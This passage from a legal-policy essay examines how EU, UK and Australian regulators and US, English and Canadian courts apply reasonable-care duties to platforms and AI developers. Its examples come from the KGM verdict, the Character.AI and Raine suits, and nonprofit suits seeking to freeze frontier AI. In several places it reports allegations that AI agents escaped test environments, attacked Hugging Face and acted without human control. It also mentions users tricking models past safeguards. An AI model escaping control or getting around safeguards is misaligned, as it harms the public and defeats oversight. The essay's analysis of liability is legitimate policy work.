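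The Commission showed that the company's safeguards often failed to prevent harm. It didn't have to show that a particular toy had injured a particular child. The fine was 63 per cent of the total the Commission had imposed under the DSA by then. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*) and said it planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). An appeal could lead the EU's judges to decide how much Article 35 demands. Until then, it is mostly up to the Commission to decide what counts as "effective".

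The DSA now covers a frontier developer's main product, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT has 159 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's commentary on the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of the questions the designation raises to stay open until the Commission begins supervising the service (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). One is how the DSA fits with Article 55 of the AI Act. The AI Act's preamble presumes that a model built into such a service meets that Act's corresponding duties, unless it poses significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. Help with a private cyberattack might well be such a risk.

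### Reasonable steps in Australia

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets the government publish expectations of online services, including that they take reasonable steps to keep their users safe. Parliament designed the law so that the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, can fine a company for not answering questions about that expectation, but not for falling short of it. In 2023 the Commissioner fined X A$610,500 over its answers about child abuse material. X lost its challenge in the Federal Court in 2024 and an appeal in 2025.

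An Australian judge has also limited what "reasonable steps" can require. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a service in Sydney, and the Commissioner ordered X to remove videos of the attack. The statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove them. X hid the videos from users in Australia, but they could still see them by disguising their location. Justice Kennett refused to extend an order that X hide the videos from everyone. He thought it unreasonable for an Australian notice to control what people in other countries could see, and the Commissioner soon dropped the case.

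Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for failing to do so. One underage account does not by itself prove a breach. The eSafety Commissioner's guidance lets platforms choose their technology but warns them not to rely only on the age a user gives. In the first weeks, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This suggests that a general duty can quickly change what big companies do, though the figure does not show how many children opened new accounts.

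The Australian government wants a broader "digital duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. An independent review by Delia Rickard, a former consumer regulator, recommended the duty, and ministers promised it in November 2024. They consulted on the details a year later, when there was still no bill.

### Why regulators began with the paperwork

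One explanation is that enforcement is still at an early stage. A regulator usually has to read a company's risk assessment before it can judge the company's precautions, so cases about assessment come first. The Commission took 19 months to decide the Temu case, two years for X and 28 months for AliExpress. Cases about precautions became common in 2026, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Ofcom is also moving on to bigger companies, and in September it opened an investigation into Aylo, which runs Pornhub (Ofcom, 2026). The Commission treated the newness of the law as a reason to reduce AliExpress's fine.

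Regulators may also be cautious about speech. The only fines for systemic risks have gone to marketplaces, over unsafe products such as chargers. The Commission has still not decided whether X deals properly with illegal posts, three years after it opened the case. Its newer accusations against social media mostly target design, such as autoplay, and not particular opinions. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, welcomes this as an attack on the root causes of harm. The Commission may also be targeting design to avoid arguments about censorship.

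Difficulty of proof probably explains more than caution about speech does. An official can prove a missing age check by visiting the site, and an unanswered letter by looking at the file. A bad risk assessment takes longer to prove, but the official still has a document to read. Proving that precautions were inadequate requires test purchases, internal data and an argument about what would have worked better. Difficulty of proof accounts for the pattern in both Britain and the EU, whereas caution about speech doesn't explain why British fines concentrate on pornography, which is also expression.

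The two explanations are hard to separate, because unsafe toys are both easy to test and unrelated to speech. TikTok's case would be a better test. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) alleges that TikTok didn't adequately assess how its features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the Commission wins, it will have proved a failure to prevent harm in a case that involves speech and where the evidence is hard to gather.

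### What a regulator of AI developers could copy

The Commission's mystery shopping would work well for AI. Officials could pose as criminals and ask a model for help with an attack, just as testers bought chargers from Temu. The faults at AliExpress also have close equivalents in AI. A seller who files a dangerous toy under the wrong category is much like a hacker who tells a model that the target is a classroom exercise. A regulator could ask a developer how often such tricks succeed and whether it closes the accounts it has promised to close. It could also require something like the "reliable metrics" that Temu must now use to check whether its measures reduce risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

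The European Commission could count AliExpress's failures because the site lists so many products. Nobody can count AI catastrophes in this way, so a regulator would have to count lesser events, such as successful attempts to get past a safeguard, and infer the risk of catastrophe from them. Experts would dispute that inference far more than they would dispute whether a charger is broken.

The small number of frontier developers would make enforcement easier. A regulator could know each company's systems well instead of choosing among 100,000 services. The leading developers also have assets that a court can seize, which is why Griffiths expects large firms to pay their fines. But companies that publish model weights from abroad could be as hard to reach as the pornography sites, and copies of a model are at least as hard to remove as the copies of banned sites that Ofcom wants its court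 orders to cover.

Blocking one country's users would also fail to protect that country from attacks that use an AI model. When a pornography site turns away British visitors, it protects British children, so Ofcom can reasonably close the case. But if a developer withdrew its model from Britain, attackers elsewhere could still use it against British hospitals. Justice Kennett's reading of "reasonable steps" would therefore be a serious problem in an AI law. Such a law should explicitly require developers to consider people at risk in the country that passes it, wherever the model's users are.

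Slow enforcement is a bigger weakness, since a developer could release several models in the 28 months that the AliExpress case took. Ofcom can ask a court to have a service cut off before an investigation ends, but Griffiths explained that this requires similar evidence to a full order. He suggested a lower threshold and a new power for Ofcom to order urgent action itself. Neither would help much after a developer had published a model's weights, so an AI regulator would need to be able to act before release.

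Fines for not answering a regulator's requests would have to be far larger for frontier AI developers. Ofcom's separate fines for this were between £20,000 and £50,000, mostly against small companies. A frontier developer would pay that much to keep damaging test logs private. The maximum fine for refusing to answer should match the maximum for breaking the main duty. Otherwise, companies with the worst records would have the strongest reason to refuse.

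In the hospital case, a regulator following the Commission's example would probably start with the developer's assessment, because it would be easier to prove that the developer had treated mixed test results as reassuring than that it should have spent $20 million on a safeguard. This is a good reason to supplement the sample duty with a separate duty to assess risks, because officials could enforce it before an attack. But the assessment duty could not replace the main duty. Temu's accepted plan consists largely of better analysis and measurement, and a developer could produce an excellent assessment of the danger and still release the model without the safeguard.

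## How civil courts apply reasonable care to platforms and chatbots

The patients' families in the hospital case could sue the developer for negligence without waiting for a regulator to act or a legislature to enact the sample duty. Negligence is the ordinary claim for compensation against someone whose carelessness has caused harm. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, American law already requires frontier developers to take reasonable care towards anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk. English law has much the same rule.

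### What the families would have to prove

The families would need to show four things, each more likely than not:

- **Duty:** the developer had to take care to protect people like the patients.
- **Breach:** it took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
- **Causation:** the patients would not have died if it had taken that care.
- **Damage:** the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

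Negligence claims, unlike safety prosecutions, require damage. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. The police may issue a ticket, but nobody can sue. Exolum broke the 1974 Act by exposing its workers to the risk of a fire, but because no fire happened, none of them could have won a negligence claim over it. Courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. If a cyberattack closed a thousand shops for a week without damaging anything physical, the owners might recover nothing from the AI developer, even if it had been careless.

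Duty is seldom in dispute when a company's own act injures someone, but people generally have no duty to stop others from doing harm. Courts make exceptions when the defendant controlled the wrongdoer or increased the danger. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the British government could owe a duty to the owner of a yacht damaged by young offenders who had escaped from an island camp while their guards slept. In 1987 the House of Lords rejected claims against Littlewoods, a retailer, after vandals set fire to its empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. Littlewoods had not known that intruders had already tried to start fires there. A developer whose agents break out of a test environment is like the sleeping guards. The developer in the hospital case is more like Littlewoods, although its tests had given it some warning.

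To prove breach, the families would have to show that a reasonable developer would have paid for the safeguard. American judges sometimes use the Hand formula to decide this.

### The kind of harm and its exact course

A defendant is liable only for a foreseeable kind of harm, but the exact way it happened need not have been foreseeable. In a 1963 House of Lords case from Edinburgh, Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion threw him in and burned him badly. The Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even if nobody could have expected an explosion.

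A year later, a factory worker lost a similar case. A colleague had knocked a cover into a bath of molten chemicals, and a previously unknown reaction made the liquid erupt and burn the worker. The Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, since both victims suffered burns. The outcome depends heavily on how broadly the judges describe the harm.

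The hospital developer would want to describe the harm narrowly, such as "criminals disable intensive care systems in three hospitals", while the families would describe it as "criminals use the model to break into computers that people depend on". The families would probably win that argument, because the developer was testing for that danger. Choi thinks a developer would have little success arguing that its model's behaviour was too unpredictable to foresee. In his view, a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible if the general nature of the harm was foreseeable.

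Van der Merwe and colleagues expect a harder argument over deliberate misuse. American courts increasingly ask whether the defendant could foresee the misuse, and developers have publicly warned about such misuse. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from claims over even foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. A developer might therefore owe the patients a duty in some states but not others.

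No English court has decided such a case. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, issued a draft statement on harm caused by AI. It concluded that existing law can deal with such harm. An AI system is not a legal person and can't be liable, so a court would ask which people or companies were at fault, using the ordinary rules of negligence. The statement doesn't bind judges, but when the taskforce said in 2019 that cryptocurrency is property, the High Court adopted that view within weeks. The draft makes it hard for a developer to argue in England that its model, and not the company, did the damage. It doesn't settle how much testing or security a reasonable developer needs.

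### Meta and YouTube on trial

Before 2026, no jury had applied reasonable care to the design of a large online platform, mainly because a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects companies from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for a 20-year-old Californian, known in court as KGM or Kaley, avoided that protection by suing over how Meta and YouTube had built their services.

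KGM had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since before she was a teenager. She testified that compulsive use had worsened her depression and her anxiety about her appearance. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). Meta blamed her troubled home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said it was more like television than social media.

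The most damaging evidence came from Meta's files. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one document on how to win over teenagers: "we must bring them in as tweens". Another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

On 25 March the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming KGM. It also found that they knew, or should have known, that their services were dangerous for children and failed to warn of the danger. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed on every question, one more than California requires. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of each to Meta. Good Morning America reported that the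 jurors' questions concerned negligence and failure to warn, though some reporters wrote that the jury had found the apps to be defective products.

The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). An appeals court could decide that features such as autoplay can't be separated from the posts they deliver, which would bring back the companies' Section 230 protection. Chatbot companies are less likely to get that protection. Choi points out that the AI system itself generates the output, whereas Section 230 covers what other people publish.

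New Mexico sued Meta under consumer protection and public nuisance law, not for negligence. On the consumer protection claim, a jury ordered Meta on 24 March to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe children were on its platforms. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim, that Meta had interfered unreasonably with the community's health or safety. In August he compared its platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for a programme to address the youth mental health crisis (Lopez (2026), in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*).

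The judge also ordered precautions, including warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. He did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or recommendation algorithms. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he reasoned that restricting those features at Meta but not at its rivals would harm the company. Meta said it would appeal. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable for following a careless custom, but he only had to make one owner pay for lost cargo. An order to redesign a product changes how a company competes from then on, so a judge has more reason to hesitate if the whole industry does the same thing. AI developers would raise this point if someone asked a court to make only one of them slow down.

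These sums are small compared with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion (Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026)). The company earns its share of KGM's award in about 37 minutes and the two New Mexico sums in about six days. But KGM's case was a test case for about 2,000 others, and $6 million in each would come to $12 billion. In August Meta settled claims by 47 states, agreeing to pay $17 billion, more than three months' profit, and to strengthen its protections for children (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The deal ended a federal trial in which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was due to testify.

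Other cases have also ended without a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta days before trial, after the other defendants had settled (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). In October, Meta settled with another teenager during her trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snap settled with two more plaintiffs during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Settlements compensate people sooner, but other companies learn little from them about what reasonable care requires.

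### Chatbots and their users

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become intensely attached to one of the chatbots. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

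In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the chatbot to the public, and that this was enough for a duty of care under Florida law. She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for complaints about the ideas it expressed. In the same ruling she declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

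Product status matters because a claimant can win by showing that a product's design was defective, without proving who at the company was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have usually said software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object, so Conway's ruling was a significant gain for claimants. The European Union settled the matter with a 2024 directive that makes software, including AI, a product. The directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

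Conway ruled before trial, at a stage when a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury considered whether the design was careless or caused the death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm but no one had stepped in. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. This reply has some force on causation but less on breach, because a company that knows some users get around a safeguard can foresee that others will too. The flags could hurt OpenAI as the memos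 hurt Meta, because they are evidence that the company had the information it needed to act.

The claims over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are closer to the hospital case because the victims were not users. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 because of messages about gun violence. Staff had considered telling the police but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. Families of the victims sued OpenAI in Canada and in California.

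The families' main difficulty is showing that OpenAI owed a duty of care. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Four years later it refused to extend the duty to a case where an offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood but had not said which one. A school in a small town is a more specific target than a neighbourhood, but that helps the families only if the messages pointed to the school. OpenAI will also argue that it is not a therapist and that its customers would object if it reported them too readily.

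Canada's Supreme Court requires evidence that the particular kind of injury was foreseeable. In 2018 it ruled against a teenager who suffered a severe brain injury in a crash after he and a friend stole a car that a garage had left unlocked with the keys inside. The majority accepted that someone might steal the car, but saw no evidence that the garage should have foreseen that teenagers would take it and drive dangerously. The Tumbler Ridge families have better evidence, since OpenAI had read the messages and thought them serious enough for a ban. If they succeed, developers would have a reason to report more users to the police, but some might choose to monitor less instead. A court could discourage developers from monitoring less by asking what a careful developer would have known, as English judges do in safety cases.

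### Asking a court to stop before anyone is hurt

All of these claimants sued after a death or an injury. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to act sooner by stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the request as covering more capable systems and research into them that AI conducts by itself.

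Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also list incidents in which they allege that models acted without human control, such as accessing an Australian government health database.

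The nonprofits could not have sued in negligence, because they have no injury to claim for. They chose California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices, and argued that the companies' conduct is also a public nuisance. These claims differ from the others in what a plaintiff has to prove and can win:

| Claim | Does someone have to be hurt first? | Does the defendant have to be careless? | Main remedy |
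|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | Compensation |
| Product liability | Yes | Not formally, but the design or warning must be defective | Compensation |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Yes | No | Compensation |
| Public nuisance | Not if the government sues; a private plaintiff needs special harm of its own | Not always | An order to stop or repair the harm |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Not if the government sues; a private plaintiff must have lost money or property | No | An order to stop |

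The nonprofits must show a loss. They may be able to do so with staff time, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association rely on the time its staff had spent responding to an insurer's policy. The larger problem is that they want the court to freeze an industry's research. California judges can decline unfair competition cases that would require them to decide complex economic policy, and this could easily be such a case. The companies will also argue that the Legislature already chose how to regulate frontier AI, through SB 53, and did not choose a ban.

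In 2008 two men made a similar request, asking a federal court in Hawaii to stop American involvement in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An appeals court rejected their case in 2010, calling the danger speculative. The nonprofits' case is much stronger, because the heads of the AI companies say their own technology could be catastrophic, whereas the physicists who built the collider said it was safe. Some of the lesser harms from AI have also already happened. But evidence that a danger is real does not show that a total freeze is the right remedy.

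The judge could order something narrower. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI alone, relies on the same statute and on public nuisance law. It concerns an attack in July 2026, when hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

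These are allegations, but a court that accepted them could order OpenAI to contain and monitor its tests. That order would be far easier to define and supervise than a ban on more capable systems. Florida has asked for something in between. Its attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November, and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit.

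### Does negligence suit catastrophes?

Choi prefers negligence because it makes courts examine what the people who build AI did. He doubts, though, that judges can find a single reasonable way to build AI while experts still disagree. He suggests judging developers by professional custom, as courts judge doctors. This approach would still expose obviously unacceptable conduct and require experts to explain their customs in court, but it would let the few frontier developers largely set their own standard.

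Van der Merwe and colleagues also want negligence to apply, but as a supplement to regulation, which they would choose if they could have only one. They argue that a jury can judge a new danger without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and that companies would find it harder to influence courts in many states than one regulator. An essay in AI Frontiers expresses distrust of both state legislators and judges without technical training, and calls for Congress to set uniform rules.

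Causation is a serious obstacle for claimants. In the earlier example, the $20 million safeguard would have halved the chance of the attack. The families must show that the safeguard would probably have prevented the attack, which requires a chance above 50 per cent. They would therefore lose even if the developer had been plainly careless. An English patient lost on similar grounds in 2005. His chance of a cure fell from 42 to 25 per cent after his doctor failed to refer him to a specialist, but the House of Lords refused to compensate him for the lost chance.

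The rule has odd results. A developer that left out one safeguard with a 30 per cent chance of stopping the attack would pay no damages. If it left out two such safeguards that worked independently, it would pay in full, because together they would have had a 51 per cent chance of stopping the attack. Safety prosecutions avoid this problem because the offence is exposing people to the risk.

Some scholars would hold AI developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, which would make developers strictly liable. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do much the same by statute. Choi objects that strict liability encourages precautions only if developers know how to prevent the harm cheaply, and otherwise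 merely punishes them. But a developer that can't make its model safe can still delay the release, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so. Choi concedes that people who think AI is not ready for release should prefer strict liability. Judges are less likely to adopt it because they rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

Bankruptcy limits what plaintiffs can recover for negligence as much as it does under strict liability. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $100 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a hundredth of what the danger justifies on safety. Insurance may not cover the rest.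 The nonprofits' complaint cites a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Weil proposes collecting some of the money early. If a model caused a small disaster that could easily have been a huge one, a jury would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In the hospital case, suppose four patients died, at a cost of $40 million, and the release had also carried the 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths. The jury could add $10 billion, so the developer would face the full expected cost while it could still pay.

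This is the most promising of the proposals, but it conflicts with American constitutional law. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and under this proposal they would be 250 times. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people who are not in the case, which probably rules out punishing it for a million deaths that never happened. A legislature could charge the same amount as a civil penalty, payable to the state, but officials would then have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, as a regulator would under the sample duty.
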